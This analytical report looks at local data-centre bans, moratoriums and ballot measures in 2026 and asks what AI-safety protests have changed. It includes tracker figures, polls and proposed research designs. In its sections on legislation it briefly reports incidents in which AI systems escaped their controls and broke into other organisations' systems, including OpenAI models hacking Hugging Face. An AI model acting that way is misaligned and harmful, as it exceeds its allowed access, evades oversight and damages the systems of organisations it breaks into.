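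A crowd probably mattered more in New Brunswick, New Jersey, in February. The redevelopment plan for a site there allowed data centres, and a developer proposed a fairly small one. More than 300 people came to the council meeting, in a room built for 80. Less than two weeks after the project became public, the council voted unanimously to remove data centres from the plan and restore a park, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Inside the Box* (2026). Electricity prices and water supplies do not change much in two weeks, so the public reaction is the most likely reason for the reversal.

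### Bans, pauses and ballots

More than 70 American cities and counties had temporarily paused data centres when Seattle voted for a moratorium in June, according to The Seattle Times' *Seattle passes moratorium on new data centers amid national backlash* (2026). Jefferson Public Radio reported that by October more than 300 had bans or moratoriums. The second figure includes permanent bans, so the real increase may be smaller than the difference between the two figures.

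Some places rejected a particular project first and wrote a general rule afterwards. Prager reports in *Trump's Mar-a-Lago neighbors vote for ban that defies the White House* that Palm Beach County, Florida, rejected a 600-megawatt centre in July and then voted 6–0 for a one-year moratorium on large data centres. In New Jersey, according to The Jersey Vindicator, a youth-led environmental group worked with officials in Neptune Township on an ordinance that made the township the state's 25th municipality to ban data centres.

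States have acted too. Maine came within one House vote of a statewide ban, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026). In July, New York's governor paused state permits for centres drawing 50 megawatts or more, the first statewide moratorium. Texas paused grid connections for large centres in August, and in September its governor, Greg Abbott, extended the pause to environmental permits. New York's governor signed an executive order and Abbott sent directives to state agencies, so neither needed a vote in the legislature.

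The Straits Times' *US midterms* (2026) reports that at least 45 local measures to restrict data centres were on the ballot on 3 November, and that nearly all passed or were about to. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 800 people. Opponents there had collected 91 signatures in three days, more than twice the number they needed, but about three quarters of voters rejected their measure. The mayor and the chamber of commerce had campaigned against it, and the data centre was already under construction, so many residents may have preferred to keep the tax revenue.

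Opponents have lost elsewhere as well:

- Saline, Michigan: residents voted against a $16 billion data centre, and construction began weeks later, Fortune (2026) reports.
- Kenilworth, New Jersey: dozens of people rallied in heavy rain on 18 July, as described in The New Republic's *The Data Center Protests Looked Typical. They Were Anything But*. Building work continued, according to Construction Owners.
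- Vineland, New Jersey: about 100 people protested against a 350-megawatt centre that their local government supports, according to WHYY's *Vineland residents are protesting AI data center*.

Residents of Geumcheon, a district of Seoul, had protested for 172 days by mid-August, demanding that officials revoke a building permit. In July, officials announced that proposed sites would need consent from most residents within 200 metres, according to The News International's *Data centre backlash hits $42bn of Europe projects*. The protest produced a policy outcome, although not the one the residents wanted.

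### How many projects have stopped

Three organisations publish totals for local opposition to data centres, but each measures something different. Data Center Watch, a project of an AI security company, counts projects that local opposition has blocked or delayed. *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (TechSpot, 2026) gives its figures for the second quarter of 2026. Heatmap Pro adds up the value of projects cancelled after sustained local opposition, and *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (Random Lengths News, 2026) summarises its findings. Relae counts projects stopped because of community pushback, and *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) gives its results.

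| Tracker | Period | What it counts | Projects | Planned investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | 2025 | Blocked or delayed | 48 | $156 billion |
| Data Center Watch | January–March 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | April–June 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Heatmap Pro | January–September 2026 | Cancelled | – | At least $260 billion |
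| Heatmap Pro | July–September 2026 | Cancelled | – | About $130 billion |
| Relae | July–September 2026 | Stopped | 16 | $64 billion |

Data Center Watch's totals are easy to misread because they combine blocked projects with delayed ones, which may still go ahead. Only $18 billion of the total in its earlier two-year count, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, was for blocked projects. But Jefferson Public Radio wrote that towns had "stopped" all $130 billion of the projects counted in the first quarter of 2026.

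Heatmap Pro's figure for the third quarter is twice Relae's, and it is unclear which is closer to the true figure. Heatmap thinks its total is too low, since only about 60 percent of projects disclose their planned investment. Relae's count also shows who ended each project. Local governments formally refused seven and ruled out four with zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five. All three trackers report much higher numbers than in 2024, when Heatmap counted six cancellations all year.

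### Why local officials are easier to move

One reason local protests can change policy is that they have to persuade only a few officials. *Linn County, Iowa just froze all new data center approvals* (Direct Message News, 2026) reports that the county voted 2–1 to freeze new data centres on its unincorporated land for 18 months. Opponents of the data centres needed only two votes there, whereas a federal law needs majorities in two chambers with 535 members in total.

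Companies can continue to train larger AI models if Congress does nothing, but a developer can't build a project that needs rezoning unless the county acts. Delay also costs developers money. Asya Walters of the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal told The News International that communities have a good chance of stopping a $10 billion project because operators spend so much before they get permission.

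This advantage disappears when existing rules already allow data centres, as they did at first in New Brunswick. Officials also need a lawful reason to refuse, and disliking AI is not one. In Manatee County, Florida, the planner Jay Stearman told commissioners that they could not legally approve a data centre that would harm local water resources or break the zoning rules or the county's development plan. He recommended a pause so that staff could study water, power, noise and design standards (Lane, 2026, *Manatee County passes moratorium on data centers*). A moratorium therefore gives a county time to write rules that it can later use to refuse data centres.

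In Gallup's March 2026 poll, 71 percent of Americans opposed having an AI data centre in their area. Heatmap's August poll put opposition at 75 percent, while a year earlier Americans had been about evenly split. With so much of the public already on their side, protesters only need to show officials that people care enough to make the effort to come to a meeting, which a packed council chamber does. Officials can also be fairly sure that many of the people in the room vote locally.

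Fortune (2026) reports that only 8 percent of Americans who oppose data centres live near one. This suggests that opposition is now partly a national political view. It does not show that the people at council meetings are outsiders, because people fighting a proposed data centre usually don't have one nearby yet.

### Would officials have acted without protest?

Texas is the weakest case for the influence of protest, despite having 18 of the July rallies, more than any other state. Abbott paused grid connections for large centres 16 days after those rallies, but on 10 June he had already ordered a review of data centres' effects on the grid and household bills, according to National Law Review's *Texas Governor Directs a Halt on Data Center Permitting* (2026). By August, data centres and other large users waiting for a connection wanted more than five times the state's peak demand, Infobae's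 *Texas bloquea todos los permisos para centros de datos* (2026) reports. Kremer and some of the other July organisers did not support moratoriums.

Abbott was also facing an election. As recently as November 2025 he had promised that Texas would be the "epicentre" of AI development. *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers* (Cobler, 2026) describes his change of course as one of a series of escalating steps before the vote. Polls and grid problems could fully explain the change. The Democrats won the governorship anyway, with a candidate who wanted an immediate moratorium.

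In Orange County, Florida, the push came from inside the government. Commissioner Kelly Martinez Semrad submitted a report on data centres in June and pursued a moratorium for months. County planners supported a pause because their code had no proper definition of a data centre. Some residents spoke in favour on 1 December, when the commission passed it, but most of the work was already done. (Martinez Semrad accidentally voted against it, having thought the vote was only about the size threshold.)

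Yet protest may have helped even there. In Central Florida Public Media's *How an Orange County commissioner ended up voting against her own data* (2026), Martinez Semrad said the commissioner's team had been following the issue "all over the country in the media". If officials in Florida learn from a fight in New Jersey, a local protest can influence a vote in another state. A study that compared counties with and without protests would miss this effect.

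Loudoun County, Virginia, offers better evidence that opposition can outweigh money. Its roughly 233 data centre buildings pay for about 39 percent of the county's budget. Amazon bought a former university campus there for $427 million in 2026, largely because the zoning seemed to allow data centres. After widespread opposition from residents and a dispute with the county over the zoning, Amazon agreed never to build data centres on the site. Freedom Bunker's *Data Center Alley Goes Dark* (2026) reports that the company will also give the county 25 acres and $5 million for housing. Officials who depended on data centres for revenue had a strong reason to accept more of them, so pressure from residents probably mattered. It is less clear whether residents needed to demonstrate or could have just written to their county supervisors.

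Heatmap's data suggest that about half of the data centre projects that met local backlash in 2026 were cancelled. That is twice the share of energy projects that local movements stopped or delayed. As with those projects, some of the cancelled data centres would have failed anyway, since developers announce far more than they build.

Researchers could study the effect of protest much better with local data centre proposals than with national laws, because hundreds of councils are making similar decisions. They could list every proposal from planning records before anyone has objected, record how many people come to the first hearing, and follow each project to its end. They could also compare hearings held on stormy and clear nights, since a storm would keep some opponents at home by chance, as rain did at the Tea Party rallies.

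### What local wins do to frontier AI

A company blocked in one town can try another. Evan Sutton, who organised one of the October protests in Seattle, told Common Dreams that the city's moratorium might push developers into the surrounding county, and called the result "whack-a-mole". Activists in Spokane were already watching a 1,000-megawatt project in nearby Airway Heights, which is outside Spokane's moratorium. The project would be nearly three times as large as Seattle's five proposals combined. The Linn County supervisor who voted against the freeze argued that it would send companies to small towns with fewer staff to negotiate with Google.

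The odds favour the company because it needs only a few sites, so almost every town has to refuse for opponents to stop it. If each town had a 90 percent chance of refusing a data centre, independently of the others, a company that asked 20 towns would still have an 88 percent chance that at least one would accept.

Local opposition has not stopped data centre construction from growing. Cleanview, a company that tracks data centres, uses satellite images to record when developers lay foundations and put up steel. Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* (2026) found that developers started 8.4 gigawatts of capacity between July and September, 28 percent less than in the previous quarter but 55 percent more than a year earlier. October was the second-biggest month on record. Data centres with a capacity of 58 gigawatts are now under construction, nearly as much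 as the 65 gigawatts already operating. Seattle's five proposals would have added 0.6 percent to the capacity under construction.

More than a third of October's new capacity came from three buildings, all for companies at or near the frontier: one in West Virginia for Anthropic, one in Michigan for Oracle and OpenAI, and one in Texas for Microsoft. Residents had voted against the Michigan campus, at Saline. Large AI companies have the resources to persist. *Data Center Development Faces a New Reality as Public Scrutiny Grows*, a law firm's analysis published in National Law Review after the election, predicts that speculative projects will suffer more than those with secured power and strong customers. Local opposition may therefore stop the weaker projects first and leave most of the frontier companies' plans intact.

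State moratoriums are a more serious obstacle because developers can't avoid them by moving a few miles. Nine states, with 41 percent of planned American capacity, have a governor or governor-elect who has imposed or promised a pause. BloombergNEF estimated that the Texas pause alone put about 20 percent of the country's planned capacity at risk. Still, these pauses mostly affect projects that have not started. The Texas pause could also end soon, because it depends on an audit that the grid operator expects to finish in mid-December, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Orders TCEQ to Pause All Permit Issuance* (2026).

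A lasting shortage of data centres would presumably slow frontier AI somewhat, since training larger models takes more computing power. But a company short of computing power can reduce other services before it reduces training. So far, the protests have probably made new data centres slower and more expensive to build, but there is no visible sign that they have held back a frontier model.

Data Center Watch found that local concerns such as bills, water, noise and property values largely motivated the opposition to data centres. Most protesters are not trying to slow AI development. Their demands on 18 July included transparency, environmental protection and well-paid union jobs. Exceptions include the organiser in Tyler, who was alarmed by unregulated AI, and Seattle councilmember Debora Juarez, who said she would halt AI development entirely if she could. A company can meet most of the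 local demands and still build the data centre.

### How the industry has responded

Josh Levi, president of the Data Center Coalition, which lobbies for the industry, told Reuters that it was working with residents to make sure data centres "strengthen, not strain" their areas. The industry also argues that other industries' water use is more significant than its own. In October, Donald Trump urged developers to pay communities or individuals a "dividend" in return for their support. A bill to make large data centres pay for their own grid upgrades passed a House committee 52–0 in July. If such measures calm residents' fears about their bills, the majority against local data centres could shrink even if views on AI stay the same.

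TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* (2026) reports that some developers are suing over refusals and have already won victories. Others question whether the opposition is local. Jefferson Public Radio mentions commentators who accuse national environmental groups of funding it, and a developer in Utah who claimed that opponents had come by bus. Some protesters do travel. Those in Atlanta came from smaller Georgia towns, because companies are building the largest centres there. Outside money may well help organise a rally, but only local residents could vote on the ballot measures in November, and nearly all of those passed.

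## What the AI demonstrations can be shown to have changed

By December 2026, three and a half years after five people protested outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, no government had paused frontier AI development, no treaty limited it, and no major company had stopped it. OpenAI had briefly paused training and Anthropic had announced a six-week delay, but both gave safety reasons of their own.

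Politicians and executives have still moved some way towards what the protesters want. The table compares each main demand with the closest thing that has happened.

| Demand | Nearest outcome by December 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A summit on AI risks | Britain hosted one in November 2023 | Nothing |
| A promise from every major company to pause if the others do | Several chief executives say they are willing to slow down | A joint commitment, and a way to check it |
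| A freeze on AI development in the United States | A bill in Congress | Enough votes to pass it |
| A treaty between the United States and China against superintelligence | A channel for AI incidents and an understanding on military AI | Any limit on what companies may build |
| Binding regulation | Laws in California, New York and Illinois | Any requirement to stop training |

The summit is the only demand in the table that a government met in full, but PauseAI's protest is very unlikely to have influenced the decision. Five people protested in Brussels on 23 May 2023, asking mainly the EU for a summit, and Rishi Sunak announced one 15 days later. He had met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic the day after the protest, and the following week hundreds of researchers and executives signed the statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

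### A bill that matches the placards

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed in September 2026, comes closest to what the protesters want. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) reports that it would also ban "AI building AI", which is Ban RSI's main demand. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026), it would direct the United States to seek international agreements. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that the bill was unlikely to pass Congress.

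The overlap could mean that Sanders listened to the protesters, or that he and the protesters listened to the same researchers. Sanders' office justified the bill by pointing to incidents in which AI systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had escaped their controls or broken into other organisations' systems. NDTV's *Bernie Sanders' New Bill Can Send OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs To Jail* (2026) reports that Sanders also cited a warning in July from more than 1,000 scientists at AI companies. Protest may still have had some influence, because a senator gains more by quoting 1,000 scientists than by quoting 200 marchers. But there is direct evidence that the incidents and the scientists' warning contributed to the bill, and no comparable evidence for the marches.

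Other members of Congress gave similar reasons. Days after OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a Democrat and a Republican introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models. In early September, ten House members from both parties cited the escaped agents when they asked their leaders to speed up AI oversight bills, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

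### Three state laws

State legislatures have gone further than Congress, but none of the three main laws on frontier AI requires a pause or stops a company from training a larger model every year. California's SB 53 makes large developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar rules but requires incidents to be reported within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

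The dates make it hard to credit the large marches with the first two laws. SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, when a good turnout for an AI protest was still a few dozen people. Illinois passed its law after the large marches, but those were in London and San Francisco. Smaller protests could have influenced any of the three laws. To find out, a researcher would have to search the committee analyses, floor debates and sponsors' statements for mentions of demonstrations, then ask the staff who drafted the bills. A mention would be some evidence of influence. The absence of any mention would be weaker evidence against it, because it would also fit what Gamson called preemption, in which a movement gets what it wants without being recognized.

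Legislators were also very active on AI when hardly anyone was protesting. They introduced more than 1,000 state bills to regulate AI in 2025, according to Computer Weekly (2026), which called the effect of grassroots action on AI regulation "unclear". That is nearly three bills a day, so a new AI bill would probably have followed within a week of any march that year.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

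Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen a few days after the 14 November 2026 rallies for a treaty. They agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how this will work. The agreement does not limit the training of more powerful models.

AI was already on the two governments' agenda before the rallies. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that at their September summit the two leaders agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and scheduled talks on AI for November. Trump also rejected the protesters' main demand at that time, saying that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

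### Other reasons for politicians to act

Several things other than protest could have had an effect, including break-ins by AI systems, warnings from insiders, professional lobbying, election money and fear of losing jobs.

Insiders have a longer record of success than protesters. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits people working inside government and regulatory bodies with Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, Britain's AI Security Institute and parts of the EU's AI Act. Trump has since rescinded the order, and the EU has delayed parts of its law. Insiders also seem to have influenced companies. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reports that warnings from current and former Anthropic employees prompted Dario Amodei to write in favour of a slowdown. His proposal fell short of a pause. According to The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different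 from America's*, he wanted an independent evaluator inside each company, with checkpoints that apply once a model shows specified dangerous abilities.

Lobbying can work with even fewer people than a small protest. The LessWrong post *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026) reports that ControlAI, a campaign group, used a team of three to persuade more than 100 British parliamentarians from several parties to back AI safety measures publicly. That is more politicians than any AI march is known to have persuaded. But Britain's AI bill has stalled, so ControlAI has changed politicians' positions without yet getting a law passed.

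Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (2026) reports that political funds linked to OpenAI and Anthropic had spent over $55 million on the 2026 races by October. It also describes a poll of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, in which about three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate funded by AI companies. Guardrails Action, which helped run the poll, campaigns for strict regulation. Election money could lead a candidate to promise strict regulation because the industry is funding an opponent, or to say little about regulation to avoid becoming the industry's next target.

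More voters worry about AI taking jobs than about it causing extinction. Common Dreams' *Fearing Mass Job Loss, Working-Class US Voters Believe Government Must Act* reports that 73 percent of about 2,500 working-class Americans surveyed feared that AI would lead to job losses. Casar, who co-sponsored the superintelligence ban, had earlier joined Senator Elizabeth Warren in proposing a tax on the use of AI to pay for jobs programmes. He may well have been worried about both job losses and extinction.

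### Telling the causes apart

These causes leave somewhat different traces:

- Incidents happen without warning. If members of Congress began to talk more about AI after the San Francisco march on 11 July but before OpenAI's disclosure later that month, the march is a candidate. If the increase began only after the disclosure, the incident is a much better one.
- Lobbyists keep records of their meetings. A researcher could check whether parliamentarians changed their position soon after a ControlAI briefing, soon after a march, or at neither time.
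- Campaign spending varies between districts, so candidates who face AI money can be compared with similar candidates who don't.
- Job fears should produce taxes, retraining and benefits. They give politicians less reason to ban recursive self-improvement.

The effect of a march can also depend on whether an incident has occurred. Suppose the chance that a legislator backs a pause is 5 percent normally, 5 percent after a march alone, 20 percent after an incident alone and 30 percent after both. The march then adds 10 points if there has been an incident and nothing otherwise. With these numbers, a study done before the summer of 2026 would have found no effect and might have wrongly concluded that marches never matter.

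Protests may also have helped to keep the rules from becoming even weaker. Britain's government had more than 530 ministerial-level meetings with AI companies and their allies, according to the LessWrong post, and the industry outnumbered every other voice by 8.7 to 1. But nobody has shown that protests had this effect, and almost any campaign without results could make the same claim.

### What the polls show

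Americans favoured slowing AI down before most of them could have heard of a protest about it. In an August 2023 YouGov survey of 1,001 people for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, 72 percent wanted to slow the development and use of AI, and 8 percent wanted to speed it up. Portfolio's *Kiderült, mennyire rettegnek az emberek a mesterséges inteligenciától* (2023) also reports that 70 percent wanted the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority.

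In a September 2026 Public First poll of 2,064 American adults for Politico, 48 percent wanted to pause AI development and 31 percent wanted it to continue. In October, 64 percent told the Associated Press and its polling partner NORC that AI was developing too fast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). The wording of the questions more likely explains the differences between these figures and the 72 percent of three years earlier than a collapse and recovery in support does. Slowing AI development is a smaller step than pausing it, and someone can think AI is moving too fast without wanting the government to do anything.

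Quinnipiac's polls in April 2025 and March 2026 can show a trend because Quinnipiac asked in both whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that 55 percent expected more harm in the second poll, up 11 points from the first. That is a large change for one year, but AI protests drew a few dozen people at most for nearly all of that year.

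According to the LessWrong post, however, the Seismic Foundation surveyed more than 10,000 people in five countries and found that concern about losing control of AI had fallen from 67 to 36 percent in two years. *Go Mobilize*, Harrison's longer study of the GM protests, described public concern about extinction from AI as stable. People may have become more worried about how AI affects their own lives and less worried about losing control of it, at least until the break-ins of 2026.

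Only a minority of Americans also remain worried about extinction. In a poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, 33 percent saw a high risk of human extinction from AI, compared with 65 percent for the loss of many jobs and 73 percent for AI hacking secure computer systems. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* adds that 40 percent of Democrats and 24 percent of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction.

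### Research on AI protests themselves

There seems to be no published study of the causal effect of an AI demonstration on opinion, politicians or companies. *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding proposal on Manifund by Social Change Lab's director, said that "virtually no empirical research exists" even on the easier question of how to get people involved.

The closest survey question comes from *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), in which respondents rated the statement "I support public campaigns to slow down AI development" from 1 to 7. The study averaged their answers with those to two questions about government regulation, so its main measure does not separate support for campaigning from support for regulation. Respondents could also support public campaigns in general but oppose the one blocking OpenAI's door.

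Two experiments tested messages that might get people to act:

- Trippenbach and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people. Risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Existential risk did worst in every demographic group.
- Social Change Lab's trial of March 2026, which the LessWrong post describes, randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58 and human extinction 14. By the end, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

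The experiments differed on which message worked best, but in all of them extinction worked worst. That is a problem for PauseAI, whose marchers in London in November talked mostly about extinction, although a group that needs a few hundred committed people may not need a message that persuades the average person. The experiments also tested what would bring people to a protest or petition, not whether their taking part would change policy.

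The LessWrong post cites a real-life example of the same pattern. About 300 people came to PauseAI's march in February, while a petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town got over 1,800 signatures. The comparison is unfair to the marchers because signing a petition takes a minute and this one opposed a specific project.

### Why ordinary polls cannot settle it

Comparing a poll taken before a march with one taken after it would need far more people than the usual 1,000.

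Suppose that support for a pause is about 50 percent and that a march raises it by one percentage point. The number of people needed in each poll is roughly:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

Here *p* is the level of support, 0.5, and *d* is the change, 0.01. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80 percent chance of detecting the change if it is real. The result is 7.84 × 0.5 / 0.0001 = 39,200 people in each poll, or 78,400 interviews altogether.

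Because *d* is squared, halving the effect quadruples the number of people:

| Change in support | People needed in each poll |
|---|---|
| 5 points | About 1,600 |
| 3 points | About 4,400 |
| 2 points | 9,800 |
| 1 point | 39,200 |
| Half a point | 156,800 |

Studies of protest are usually much smaller. For Social Change Lab's *Disruptive climate protests in the UK didn't lead to a loss*, YouGov surveyed about 2,000 people before, during and after a wave of climate protests. Two polls of that size, with different people in each, have at least an 80 percent chance of detecting a change only if it is about 4.4 percentage points or more.

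A one-point change would also be a remarkable achievement. Britain has roughly 54 million adults, so a march of 300 people would have to win over 540,000 of them, or 1,800 per marcher.

Money is another obstacle. Social Change Lab proposed spending about $13,000 to recruit 1,600 participants, or roughly $8 each. At that price, the 78,400 interviews would cost over $600,000, more than PauseAI's global organisation spent in its first three years.

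Asking the same people twice makes a small change much easier to detect, because most of them will give the same answer both times and the differences between people cancel out. If the correlation between the two sets of answers is 0.8, about 7,800 people are enough to detect a one-point change. The 1,415 people whom Social Change Lab followed through the M25 blockade would be enough to detect a change of about 2.4 points.

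Even huge polls taken a week before and a week after PauseAI UK's march on 21 November could not show what caused a change in support. During those two weeks, Trump and Xi met, Anthropic listed its shares and protesters rallied in other cities. Any of these events could explain a one-point rise.

### Show legislators a march, or no march

A better design would extend the Belgian experiment with television clips by adding politicians who see no protest at all. American state legislators would be good participants. There are more than 7,000 of them, and their votes decide laws like SB 53. A researcher could assign them at random to one of four short news reports:

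| | No incident | Incident |
|---|---|---|
| No protest | General news about AI | AI system breaks into a company |
| Protest | The same news, plus a march of 300 | The same break-in, plus a march of 300 |

Comparing the rows would give the effect of the march, and comparing the columns that of the incident. The table would also show whether a march has more effect after an incident. The researcher could then vary the crowd between 24, 300 and 3,000 people, with matching footage, and give the same expected turnout in every version, to separate the effect of the crowd's size from the effect of surprise.

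This would need more participants than the 269 politicians in Belgium. If answers on a scale from 0 to 10 have a standard deviation of 2.5 points (a guess), 600 legislators would give the study 80 percent power to detect an effect of about 0.6 points, which is larger than the effect of any single feature in the Belgian clips. Detecting an effect of 0.35 points with the same power would take about 1,600 legislators. Recruiting that many is ambitious but not unrealistic, since Leuschner persuaded more than 1,000 local politicians to take part in each of two surveys.

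The experiment would still guarantee that participants hear about the march, and it would record their intentions instead of their votes. The researcher could get a more concrete measure a few weeks later, for example by having a real constituent invite participants to a briefing on AI and counting how many accept.

### Choose the cities by lot

Researchers could also compare cities before and after planned marches, if organisers chose the cities at random. A small movement can arrange this more easily than a large one because it can't march everywhere anyway. If PauseAI or Irreplaceable had 40 suitable cities and enough volunteers for 20, it could choose the 20 at random. It would lose almost nothing and learn much more about what its marches changed.

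A study should measure local news stories about AI, calls to representatives, new volunteers and council motions rather than opinion, for the reasons above. These are easier to count, and a few dozen people might plausibly change them. The result could still be ambiguous. If councillors proposed AI motions in 6 of the 20 cities with marches and 2 of the 20 without, a gap at least that large would arise by chance nearly a quarter of the time. A clear result would probably require several rounds of marches.

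Researchers would also need a full list of protests, including those that went badly. *The World Is Already Resisting AI* (Molnar, 2026) describes the AI Resist List, a public database of lawsuits, strikes, community campaigns and other opposition to the AI industry around the world. Its compilers contacted every group before publication and, with one exception, included only those that agreed. This protects activists, but it makes the list more useful for finding cases than for estimating how often protest works.

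### Write down the prediction first

Organisers can nearly always find something encouraging after a march. Suppose they look for 20 independent signs of success, such as a minister's remark or a new bill, and each has a 5 percent chance of appearing in the following month even if the march achieved nothing. The chance that at least one appears is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent.

A group can avoid this by making a public prediction beforehand. PauseAI UK could announce, for example, that at least three members of parliament will mention its next march in the House of Commons within 30 days, and that it will count anything less as a failure. It should also record how often members mentioned earlier marches. This costs nothing, and even groups too small for an experiment could do it. Mentions of the march would show that those members had heard of it, but would not prove that it caused members to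 mention AI in general.

### Ask the officials

Interviews are the most direct way to find out whether a protest reached decision-makers. The interviewer should start by asking what put AI on the official's agenda, and bring up protests only if the official has not done so, because an official who is asked about protests may claim to remember one just to be polite. Emails, diaries and briefing notes from the time are more reliable than memory, and freedom of information laws make some of them public.

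San Francisco would be a convenient place to begin. Mediafax reports that the September march ended at City Hall. The marchers' request for a local AI emergency was specific and had a date, and only a dozen or so offices had to deal with it. An interviewer could ask each office whether anyone had read the request, discussed it or drafted a reply.
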